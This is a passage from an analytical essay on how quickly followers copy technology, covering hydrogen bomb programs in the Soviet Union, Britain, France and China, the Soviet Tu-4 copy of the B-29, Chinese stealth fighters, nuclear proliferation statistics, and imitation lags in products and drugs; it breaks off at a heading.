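Hirsch and Mathews proposed another way the secret could have reached Moscow. The American test of November 1952 threw debris into the upper atmosphere, where winds carried it round the world, and skilled chemists might have learned something from it about how the bomb worked. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, a senior government science adviser, had worried about this before the test. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the debris would "definitely" have helped the Soviets, and that they would have needed about three years to use it. Hirsch and Mathews admitted they could not show that anyone in the Soviet Union had done so.

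Soviet records that have since come out count against the theory. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), a top-secret report, describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of debris from American tests. The study took place between March and June 1954. Soviet scientists had collected some debris from the 1952 test in March 1953, but it had only about a hundredth of the radioactivity that the report gives as necessary for a thorough analysis. The earliest known Soviet record of the two-stage idea, a short memorandum by Sakharov and Zeldovich, dates from January 1954, before the study began.

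Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, who had worked in the Soviet weapons laboratory, replied to Hirsch and Mathews in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996) and denied that the idea had come from American fallout. Goncharov, another veteran of the laboratory, acknowledged that espionage had aided the early theoretical work but insisted that many important ideas were independent. Veterans have an obvious interest in saying so, but Wellerstein and Geist, who do not, reach the same conclusion from declassified documents. Even after Soviet scientists had their own design, they were unsure whether the American bombs worked the same way, which would be odd if they had copied one. Wellerstein and Geist also point out that the security services would have had good reason to claim credit for the idea, because Sakharov became a prominent dissident. In 2008 a book by Thomas Reed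 and Danny Stillman blamed an unidentified spy at Los Alamos, but historians quoted in Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) called the case sketchy.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, thought the Soviets would probably have succeeded much later without the American test. He thought the fallout helped them, but so did the news of the explosion. The American explosion was more than 20 times as powerful as the layer cake, so the Soviets could tell that some much better method existed. The Soviet two-stage idea appeared 14 months after the American test, which is consistent both with York's view and with the explanation that Wellerstein and Geist prefer, in which the idea grew out of years of work on the layer cake and the difficulty of enlarging it.

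The evidence is better for Britain, which could study debris openly. The United States let British aircraft sample the clouds from its spring 1954 tests, and Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb that June. Norris thinks the samples may have given British scientists some shortcuts. Bethe recalled that the British told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris the Americans had passed to them from the Soviet test of November 1955.

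But John Ward, a theoretical physicist who joined the British weapons laboratory early in 1955, said that he worked the idea out for himself within six months, before that Soviet test. When he arrived, he had found a detailed design of the Super in his office. According to the London Review of Books, Penney, who ran the laboratory, was unimpressed by Ward's solution, and Ward left, though colleagues continued the work. Both stories can be true if the Soviet debris persuaded the laboratory of something Ward had already proposed. Penney and Cook were also racing against a possible ban on nuclear tests, which helps explain why Britain went from decision to test in 41 months.

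### France: the answer in a drawer

Besides knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built, the designers at Limeil knew roughly the size, weight and power of the American bombs stored in Europe, from tips and from magazines such as *Aviation Week*. But Billaud recalls the information as so cryptic that they didn't know what to do with it.

They also had no official support until 1966. In May 1963 de Gaulle's Defence Council chose a large fission bomb for the future submarine fleet. On 27 January 1966, soon after demanding a hydrogen bomb test by 1968, de Gaulle visited Limeil and asked about progress. Billaud told him that a weapon would take at least four years. In the car, de Gaulle wondered whether capable people could be hired, and that spring a shock-wave specialist with little background in nuclear physics replaced Billaud.

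Early in April 1967, Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, wrote a short report containing the idea the French lacked. He was reserved and did not even mark it secret. Luc Dagens, the head of his branch, told Billaud it had to work, but continued with his own designs. Billaud, who had proposed part of the approach, was put off by how unusual Carayol's version looked, and regrets it. Five months later, at a meeting in Burgundy, the program's managers scheduled a test of Carayol's design for the summer of 1968, alongside two of Dagens's.

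On 19 September 1967, the French military attaché in London arrived in Paris with a message from Cook, who had run the British program ten years earlier. It was brief and technical, with no drawings or detailed calculations. One of the four managers who heard it declared at once that Carayol's design was right, and within two days the whole program had switched to it. The French also prepared a device in case the British were misleading them. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968 and a second on 8 September.

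Billaud estimates that the tip saved one or two months, since Carayol's design was already on the schedule and calculations would soon have ruled out the others. A minister credited him and two other scientists with the success, so he has a reason to play down Cook's part. Still, the order of events supports him, because Carayol's report dates from April and the message came in September. Billaud also says that without the report the managers would have struggled to understand the message and might have suspected a trick. The same message in 1965 could have saved as much as two years, if the managers had believed it.

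Billaud is almost certain that Cook acted with his government's approval, because Britain wanted to join the Common Market and de Gaulle was keeping it out.

### China: an early start

Bethe called the speed of the Chinese "a puzzle to which I have no solution." They were fast partly because they began work on the hydrogen bomb long before their first fission test. In December 1960, while others were designing the fission bomb, Peng Huanwu set up a group at another institute to study the theory of the hydrogen bomb. Yu Min, the physicist who later found a workable design, joined the following month, and the group grew to nearly 40 people.

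Liu Jie, the minister in charge, had asked the head of the Soviet advisers how a hydrogen bomb differed from a fission bomb, but got no satisfactory answer. China did obtain an incomplete version of the Soviet layer cake design. Zhang could not establish how, though the 1957 accord had promised a sample of such a bomb. In 1963 Peng's team at the weapons institute filled in the missing data, and after about a year concluded that the design could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

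Researchers then got special permission to borrow the Beijing library's foreign newspapers, including every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, and reportedly carried them away in jeeps. They found only a sentence crediting the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Teller's. Photographs helped a little more. Zhou Guangzhao, one of the institute's leaders, brought a pile of magazines to a workshop and pointed out that foreign nuclear missiles were the wrong shape to hold a layer cake, so the designs inside had to rest on some other principle. This gave the Chinese reason to doubt the layer cake, but they still didn't know what the other principle was.

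In February 1965 the government set a target of 1968 for the first hydrogen bomb. Several ideas failed that spring, and in July the planners returned to the layer cake and decided to enlarge it as an interim step. More than 50 researchers went to Shanghai in late September to work on it with the computers there. A programmer entered a wrong number and got a simulated explosion of startling power, which gave the team a clue to what a real design would have to achieve. Yu had already been looking for a different principle, and by early November calculations supported the one he had found. In December the ministry made it the main plan and kept the enlarged layer cake as a backup until the test a year later. Yu said afterwards that a slower decision would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which began in May 1966.

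Zhang concludes that China succeeded without foreign help, but draws largely on Chinese memoirs and official histories, whose writers had reason to claim this. Soviet specialists helped design the plant for the bomb's fusion fuel in 1958, which must have saved time later. Some accounts also say that Fuchs, by then free and living in East Germany, discussed hydrogen bombs with a senior Chinese physicist in July 1959. Zhang thinks Fuchs may have influenced one early Chinese model, which the team discarded in 1965.

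In January 1967 Peng guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year. The Chinese moved their full-strength test forward from October to July, and "being ahead of France" became a slogan. The French were also hurrying, for fear that China would test first. China tested on 17 June, 14 months before France.

### How long the idea took

In the four countries where the dates are known, the time from writing down the two-stage idea to testing it was similar, at about 20 months in the United States, 22 in the Soviet Union, 17 in France and 20 in China. The time from the first fission test to the two-stage idea varied far more, from about a year in China to seven years in France.

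Much of that difference disappears if the count starts when a government made the hydrogen bomb a priority. Teller and Ulam had their idea about 14 months after Truman's first order of January 1950. Carayol's came 15 months after de Gaulle's demand, and Yu's came nine months after China set its target. Britain took about a year, if Ward's account is right. The Americans were about as quick as the French, even though the French already knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible and the Americans did not. These are only a few cases, and the count leaves out the years of earlier work that physicists had done in each country.

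The Soviet Union does not fit the pattern. Stalin signed his hydrogen bomb decrees in early 1950, but the two-stage idea came almost four years later. His physicists spent much of that time building a different bomb of their own invention. It worked, and the French and the Chinese had no equivalent.

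## The Tu-4 and other copied machines

After 1952, countries that wanted a hydrogen bomb knew that a working design existed but had to find it themselves. Soviet aircraft designers in 1945 had a complete American bomber to copy, but Soviet factories could not make many of its parts.

The copied bomber was the B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced of the Second World War. The United States had repeatedly refused to supply it to the Soviet Union. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* describes how a damaged B-29 landed in the Soviet Far East in July 1944 and two more, short of fuel, followed in November. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so international law allowed it to hold aircraft that landed there after raids on Japanese targets, and it kept all three.

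Soviet pilots began testing the aircraft in January 1945, using American manuals they found on board. On 22 June Stalin launched a program to build an exact copy, later named the Tu-4, within two years. He put Andrei Tupolev in charge and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already designing.

### Taking a B-29 apart

Tupolev's engineers dismantled one B-29, kept another on the ground for reference and went on flying the third. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, based largely on the writings of Leonid Kerber, an engineer on the project, reports some 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings by a thousand draftsmen. The engineers measured, weighed and photographed each part. They also had to work out what it was made of, because many of the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were new to them. More than 900 factories and research institutes took part. Each ministry named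 an official who had to explain late or faulty parts to Beria, who also ran the atomic bomb program.

Stalin wanted an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others. Tupolev's team reproduced even a repair patch on the fuselage and the colour of the interior paint, so that nobody could denounce them to the secret police for disobedience. They had to depart from the original where Soviet industry could not match it. The B-29's standard skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, a size Soviet mills could not roll, so the engineers worked out how strong each panel had to be and chose Soviet sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. They also accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules required, to avoid more redesign. The Tu-4 was only about 1% heavier than the B-29.

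Tupolev used a Soviet engine in the Tu-4 instead of copying the B-29's Wright R-3350. Soviet factories had built earlier Wright engines under licence for years and developed them further, and he chose a descendant of these that was slightly more powerful than the R-3350 on paper. Soviet engineers did copy the B-29's remote-controlled guns, which gunners aimed through analog computers, although Western observers had thought this was beyond Soviet industry. At first, no Soviet factory could make tyres large enough for the aircraft, so the government sent agents abroad to buy them as war surplus.

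### What the copy saved

The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. The B-29 had taken 25 months from the contract for its prototypes in August 1940 to its first flight in September 1942. However, the first B-29 was a prototype, while the first Tu-4 came off a production line. A fairer comparison is with the first B-29 from the factory in Wichita, which flew in June 1943, 34 months after the contract, so the copy was 11 months faster. The Soviets then lost most of this advantage. B-29s first flew in combat in June 1944, less than four years after the contract, while Tu-4s became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, three to four years after the order.

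The Americans had spent heavily to develop the B-29 quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, and notes that the first aircraft flew before its makers had designed many of the key systems.

The time saved by copying depends on how long Tupolev would have taken to build his own bomber instead. His cancelled design was similar to the B-29, with a planned range of 6,500 kilometres carrying four tons of bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' website. Ingenium reports that the Soviet bomber force did not expect a long-range bomber of its own until the early 1950s. If that was right, copying saved between one and four years. Tupolev thought his design could surpass the B-29, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. He could have put the B-29's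 electronics into his own aircraft, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Copying the B-29 reduced the risk of failure more clearly than it saved time. American crews had already shown in combat that the bomber's wings, structure and pressurised cabins worked, so Tupolev ran no risk of spending two years on a bad design. Khariton copied the American atomic bomb for the same reason. The Tu-4 still had failures, including runaway propellers, landing gear that would not extend, and engines that overheated and caught fire. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* treats some of these as American flaws that the Soviets had copied. This may be true of the propellers, but the Tu-4's engines differed from the B-29's, so their fires were probably a common problem of powerful new engines.

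Copying the B-29 also tied the Soviet air force to a 1940 American design. The Tu-4 could have reached New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. A Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, but by then jet fighters were shooting down American B-29s over Korea. Soviet jet bombers began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

The Soviet Union built about 850 Tu-4s, and its factories learned to work with new materials, electronics and much finer tolerances. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet missile program, later adopted Tupolev's system of making named officials responsible for parts. The factories might have learned many of the same lessons from building Tupolev's own bomber design if Stalin had given it the same priority, but suppliers would not have had finished American parts to match.

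### Four more copies

The Soviet Union copied many other foreign machines. Four of them differ in what the engineers had to work from.

| Original | First worked | What the Soviet Union obtained | Soviet copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket, Germany | October 1942 | parts, factories and engineers, 1945–46 | R-1, first successful flight October 1948 |
| Nene jet engine, Britain | October 1944 | engines, on sale from 1946 | RD-45, in production by 1948 |
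| Sidewinder missile, United States | September 1953 | one unexploded missile, 1958 | K-13, in service by about 1960 |
| System/360 computers, United States | announced April 1964 | manuals and software, late 1960s | ES series, first machines in 1972 |

With the V-2, the Soviets had the rocket itself, documents and people who knew the work. In October 1946 they deported hundreds of German specialists, including rocket engineers, to the Soviet Union. A year later they launched V-2s assembled largely from German parts, but it took them another year to fly the R-1, which they made from Soviet materials. That extra year roughly indicates how much they still had to learn about production once they could assemble and fire the rocket.

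The British government approved the sale of Nene engines in September 1946. Soviet designers put one in the prototype of the MiG-15 fighter, which flew in December 1947, while factories were still learning to copy the engine. The factories had particular trouble with the heat-resistant alloy for the turbine blades. Buying working engines let the Soviets develop the aircraft while they copied the engine. MiG-15s with engines descended from the Nene later shot down B-29s over Korea.

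Argentina also had the Nene, and an experienced German designer, Kurt Tank, used it in a fighter called the Pulqui II. Argentina produced only a few prototypes. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* counts this as one of three national fighter programs that failed, and attributes the failure to the program's dependence on President Perón, whom a coup removed in 1955.

The Sidewinder missile was the quickest to copy. In September 1958, one lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding during a battle with Taiwanese aircraft. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which had a copy in service about two years later. The Sidewinder was small and had few moving parts, and a Soviet engineer later compared it to a university course in missile design.

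In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, mainly to gain access to IBM's software. Soviet and East European engineers built machines that ran the same instructions, but designed much of the circuitry themselves. The first appeared in 1972, two years after IBM had announced the successor to System/360, so like the Tu-4 it was already behind its model's successor when it arrived. Unlike a copied bomber, it gave its owners a supply of foreign programs. The decision also took money and people away from the Soviet Union's own computer designs.

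### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that cases like these are a poor guide to modern weapons. A follower gains from copying only if it has, or can easily build up, the necessary laboratories, test facilities and skilled workforce, which they call absorptive capacity. The first mover's know-how must also spread easily. They think both conditions have become much less likely to hold since the early twentieth century because weapons have become much more complex.

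By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, compared with 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. More parts can interfere with one another in more ways, and engineers learn to prevent this mostly through years of testing. Factories also have to be more precise. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from a stealth aircraft's surface can make it easier to detect on radar. A Soviet spy ring obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

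Skilled people have also become less useful to a follower, because each now knows a smaller part of the whole system. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what the team knew. Organisations can even lose knowledge they once had. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli expected machine learning to assist engineers' judgment without replacing it, but that is less certain now that AI can help copy software.

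They test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had limited access to British technology and had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery, but it matched the new ships within three to five years. It could draw on its steel and chemical industries, whose skills transferred to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

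China had much more help when it set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, in 2007, 2009 and 2011. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, bought foreign engines and built Russian fighters under licence. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, which was about as long as the F-22 had taken. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in stealth, software and above all engines, on which China had spent some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015.

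Foreign help may have saved China time even though the J-20 took as long to develop as the F-22. In the late 1990s China had built only combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, whereas American companies had already built stealth aircraft before the F-22. Without foreign help, China might have needed 30 years. Gilli and Gilli's cost comparison is also weak. They put China's saving at 14 to 20%, but the prices they cite, $100 to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. Those prices are also for single aircraft, whereas copying mainly saves money on development.

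Better evidence comes from a 2017 American study, which estimated that restarting F-22 production six years after it stopped would cost $10 billion. The United States had the drawings and much of the experience, so most of that cost must have been for things documents cannot supply.

The Tu-4 is hard to reconcile with the theory. The Soviet Union built this 105,000-part copy of the American B-29 in two years, although Western experts thought its industry incapable of doing so. They underestimated Soviet absorptive capacity, so similar judgments about China deserve some suspicion. However, the B-29 had no software, and Soviet engineers could see and measure everything they had to reproduce, whereas much of what makes a modern fighter work is not visible in the finished aircraft.

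### Chinese fighters since 2019

Gilli and Gilli's assessment of the J-20 is now out of date. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and calls them relatively immature. By mid-2025 China had about 300, and factories were building around 120 of an improved version a year. China was also starting to produce a second stealth fighter. *The J-36 and Shenyang Stealth Fighters* (Erickson 2024) recounts that footage of two further designs appeared on 26 December 2024. Both were tailless, which is meant to make aircraft harder to detect.

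At least two Chinese air-to-air missiles also have a longer range than their American and European equivalents, according to RUSI. Chinese engineers can't have copied that range from a Western missile, because none had it, though they may have used foreign components or ideas to reach it.

Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, but they did not predict that it would fail. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American research organisation that advises the government, attributes most of China's current military capability to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology through purchases, reverse engineering, theft and closer links between civilian and military industry. The two accounts are compatible if decades of licensed production and copying gave China the industry it needed to design its own weapons. In that case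 copying helped a great deal, but more by training Chinese industry than by speeding up the development of any one aircraft.

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the argument itself. Horowitz had earlier written that copying specific technologies is not difficult and that militaries might increasingly "loot" technology with commercial uses. The second claim fits China's progress in radar and electronics, where RUSI notes that its civilian industry is strong. It fits stealth coatings and fighter engines less well, since they have few commercial counterparts.

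China also appears to spend much less than the United States on military research. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) gives outside estimates of $20 to $50 billion a year for China, against about $140 billion for American research, development and testing. The difference is consistent with a large saving from coming second, but China publishes no breakdown of its spending, and the same money pays for more engineers there, so the real gap is smaller and its cause is uncertain.

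The quality of China's stealth aircraft is still in dispute. Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, doubts that China has matched American stealth, and nobody outside the Chinese military can test a J-20 against an F-22. Production figures are weak evidence of quality, but they do show that China can make a complex aircraft in large numbers.

Engines remain the best support for Gilli and Gilli's argument. The J-20 first flew with Russian engines, and by 2021 China was showing it with Chinese ones from the WS-10 series. Its designers wanted the more powerful WS-15 from the start. That engine is meant to let the J-20 fly faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in its exhaust, which the F-22 has been able to do since 2005. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, and Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally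 flies with WS-15 engines* describes a picture of what seems to be a production aircraft with them. But two J-20As at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, suggests that the WS-15 may have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10s good enough.

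## Statistics on imitation: bomb programs, products and drugs

The history of China's fighters covers one country and one kind of machine, so there is always room to argue about what China could have done alone. Statistics on many programs can show whether followers in general get faster as knowledge spreads. For nuclear weapons, they suggest that followers got slower.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 countries whose leaders decided to build a bomb. He measures each program from that decision until the first successful test, the first usable weapon if there was no test, or the point when the government gave up. All seven programs that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average.

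| Country | Start | Outcome when Hymans wrote | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | gave up | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | gave up | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | gave up | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | gave up | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | gave up | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | undecided | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | gave up | 6 |

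Experts had expected the opposite. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make bombs. Reed and Stillman, in their history of nuclear weapons, thought a well-industrialised country could build one in under three years. All ten countries in the table knew that a bomb works, and they could read far more about it than Kurchatov or Penney could.

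### Why later programs were slower

Hymans blames management. Keeping linked centrifuges spinning at high speed for months takes large numbers of scientists and technicians who care about the work and do it meticulously. He argues that leaders get this kind of work by respecting their staff's professional standards. Where state institutions are weak, nothing stops a ruler from interfering and unintentionally thwarting the program. Hymans supports this with case studies of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina.

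He also rejects some technical explanations. The later countries did not lack experience. Nearly all of them had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started without one and finished quickly. The choice of material doesn't explain the pattern either. Apart from the United States, which used both, six countries first succeeded with plutonium and three with uranium, including two of the poorest, China and Pakistan.

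Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Countries with weak institutions usually also have weak industry and little money, and ten cases are too few to separate the effects. The strongest industrial powers that wanted a bomb had one by 1960, so later programs came mostly from countries less able to build the plants. The first programs were also more urgent. Hymans replies that a program can succeed without determined leaders, because several French prime ministers tried to ignore the decision of 1954 and France still tested a bomb in 1960. This counters the claim that wavering leaders always ruin a program, but France's engineers were building plutonium reactors the whole time.

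The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, the year at which Hymans divides his list. Members that broke the promise had to work in secret, and suppliers increasingly controlled what they exported. The treaty may have lengthened later programs, but programs were already slowing down before then. In Hymans's figures, the first four countries took between three and six years, while China took nine, Israel 15 and India ten.

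Some governments also stopped for reasons unrelated to how hard the work was. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. He says that seven of them stopped well short of a bomb, either by choice or because others persuaded them. The table dates the end of Syria's program to 2007, when Israeli aircraft bombed the building where it was apparently constructing a reactor. We can infer little from these endings about whether the engineers would have succeeded. But they don't explain Pakistan's 18 years or North Korea's 29, which raise the average.

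The list depends on judgments about which countries were seriously trying to build a bomb. Hymans started from a data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, removed Argentina, and added Yugoslavia and Syria. With their list unchanged, three of nine later programs would have succeeded instead of three of ten. A bigger problem is that he leaves out countries he thinks only explored the idea, such as wartime Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. A country that gives up early is likely to look in hindsight as if it never seriously tried. Counting those four as failures gives seven successes out of ten before 1970 and three out of eleven after, so the success rate still falls. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, also counts 17 weapons programs and ten countries that acquired weapons, out of 31 that at least explored the possibility.

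Hymans's numbers are therefore good evidence that a lack of knowledge did not hold later programs back. They don't prove that the knowledge was worthless, because nobody knows how long North Korea would have taken if no bomb had ever exploded.

### Home-built centrifuges

The history of the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, suggests that one large part of building a bomb did become easier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s model without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Kemp studied some twenty national programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. By Jenkins's account of the article, 13 of 20 countries that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number at 14.

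According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, technology was once a real barrier, but it faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing tools surpassed what a centrifuge requires. American officials had been less sure how far centrifuges could spread. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an estimate that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country.

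"Without outside help" means only that no foreign government or supplier took part. By the time most of these countries began, the information they needed was public. Some of what the West knew about centrifuges came from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist. He had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner and, after his release, briefed American officials in Washington in early 1957, according to the National Security Archive. With German prisoners' help, the Soviet program had solved the problems that stopped the American one during the war.

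Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp counts countries that got a machine to work, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never tried to build a bomb. Hymans counts whole weapons programs, most of which had to succeed at several such tasks in secret. Both also find that some governments could not manage the research. Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions. He thinks export controls make this problem worse, and Jenkins adds that the controls force a country to spend time developing and troubleshooting what it might otherwise have bought. A country can therefore take longer than its predecessors even if it finds the technology easier.

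### What it costs to imitate a product

Companies leave better records than secret weapons programs, and their imitators usually save time. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Schwartz and Wagner published the first measurements in 1981, and Mansfield summarises them in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The researchers chose firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries of the north-eastern United States more or less at random, and then chose 48 of their recent new products. For each product, they compared the cost and time of developing the original with those of a legal imitation, from applied research through the factory to the marketing launch. On average, imitating cost about 65% as much as innovating and took about 70% as long.

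Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about a seventh, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. In many of those cases, the innovator had know-how from years of making related products, which its patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily get. These cases give a rough measure of how often such tacit knowledge cancels the advantage of coming second.

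A patent describes how an invention works, but the law forbids others to use the invention, so patents both help and hinder followers. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, because without a patent a rival could often cheaply find out what a new drug contained and start making it. For two products that firms had kept secret, patents would have made imitation cheaper and faster by disclosing how the products worked. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

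These ratios come closer to measuring time saved than any figure for the bomb programs, because they compare an imitator's development time with the innovator's. They are still imperfect, because imitators were different firms with different skills and budgets, and for 14 of the 48 products no imitator existed yet, so the innovator supplied an estimate. The study also covered only products that reached the market. If the innovators' costs left out abandoned projects, as seems likely, the study missed part of what a follower gains by never trying them. Plant and marketing costs, however, limit a follower's savings, since it must pay for both however much it knows.

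The ratio of imitation time to innovation time doesn't give the follower's lag, which also depends on when the follower starts. In a survey Mansfield published in 1985, 100 American firms reported that rivals generally learned of a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and that within about a year rivals knew in detail how a new product or process worked. Suppose a product takes five years to develop and an imitator needs 70% of that, or three and a half years. An imitator that starts on launch day finishes three and a half years after the innovator. One that learns of the decision after 18 months and starts at once finishes on the same day as the innovator. In practice it would be slower, because it would have no finished product to study and would know that a competitor believed in the idea but not whether it worked.

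Some followers are also better than others at using what they learn. Mansfield found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that Japanese firms developed products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they started from technology that someone else had invented. Firms and countries that spend more on their own research also tend to adopt other people's inventions sooner. The absorptive capacity that Gilli and Gilli describe seems to matter for chemicals and electronics as well as for fighters.

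### Followers that were already running

The average time before an innovation faced a competitor fell from about 33 years around 1900 to under three and a half in 1967–86, according to a study by Agarwal and Gort of 46 innovations in many industries, cited in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004). Agarwal and Gort attribute the drop mainly to skilled workers changing jobs more often, faster spread of technical information, more potential competitors and growing markets. The first two help followers learn from earlier developers, but the last two would shorten the gap even if followers learned nothing.

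DiMasi and Paquette identified 72 drug classes, groups of drugs with a similar structure or the same way of working, whose first member reached the American market between 1960 and 1998. The ulcer drug Tagamet was the only drug in its class for almost six years after August 1977, until Zantac arrived. The painkiller Celebrex, approved on the last day of 1998, had less than five months before Vioxx arrived. The median gap between the first and second drugs in a class fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s.

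That does not by itself show that copying got faster, because it also depends on when the later companies began. DiMasi and Paquette traced how far along in development each later drug was when the first in its class won approval.

| First drug in the class approved | Later drugs already in human trials | Later drugs already in final-stage trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
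| 1980–84 | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 67% |

In recent decades, most "followers" in drug development were already racing the eventual winner. They had picked the same target from the same published biology and happened to finish later. DiMasi told Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, that work on the first drug to win approval often began later than work on its competitors. The approval can't have prompted those competing projects, because they were already under way.

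The bottom rows of the table overstate the change. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, and DiMasi and Paquette counted only later drugs approved by the end of 2003. A company that started from nothing after a first approval in 1997 could hardly have finished in time to be counted, so nearly all the later drugs in those rows had to come from companies that were already racing. DiMasi and Paquette mention this problem but think it minor, because few companies would enter a class that already has several drugs. The rows for the 1980s are more reliable because they leave at least 14 years for a true imitator to appear, and they already show half to two-thirds of later drugs in trials. Later figures from the same research centre suggest that the gap did not keep shrinking smoothly. The median gap was 4.7 years for classes that opened between 1998 and 2004 and 2.3 years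 for 2005 to 2011, according to Applied Clinical Trials. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*, which covers 43 classes, gives 2.7 years.

Some of the companies counted as racers may also have been imitators, because approval is the last of several public signs that a drug works. A company may publish encouraging results in patients years before approval, and a rival that starts work because of them will already be in trials when the drug is approved, so it counts as a racer. The data rule out imitation that waits for approval, but they don't show how much each company learned from the others before then.

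The drug industry has an interest in this argument, because critics call later drugs wasteful copies. Its American trade association helped pay for *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011), which again describes a race. The approval dates are public, so the funding is more reason to question the interpretation than the shrinking gaps between approvals.

Companies that follow a first-in-class drug save little time in testing. *Timelines of translational science* covers 102 drugs approved between 2010 and 2014. First-in-class drugs spent an average of 9.8 years in clinical trials, and the rest spent 8.9. General progress in the field apparently made a bigger difference. Drugs that entered trials before the underlying technology was mature spent 11.5 years in them, compared with 8.5 years for drugs that entered afterward.

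### A table of lags

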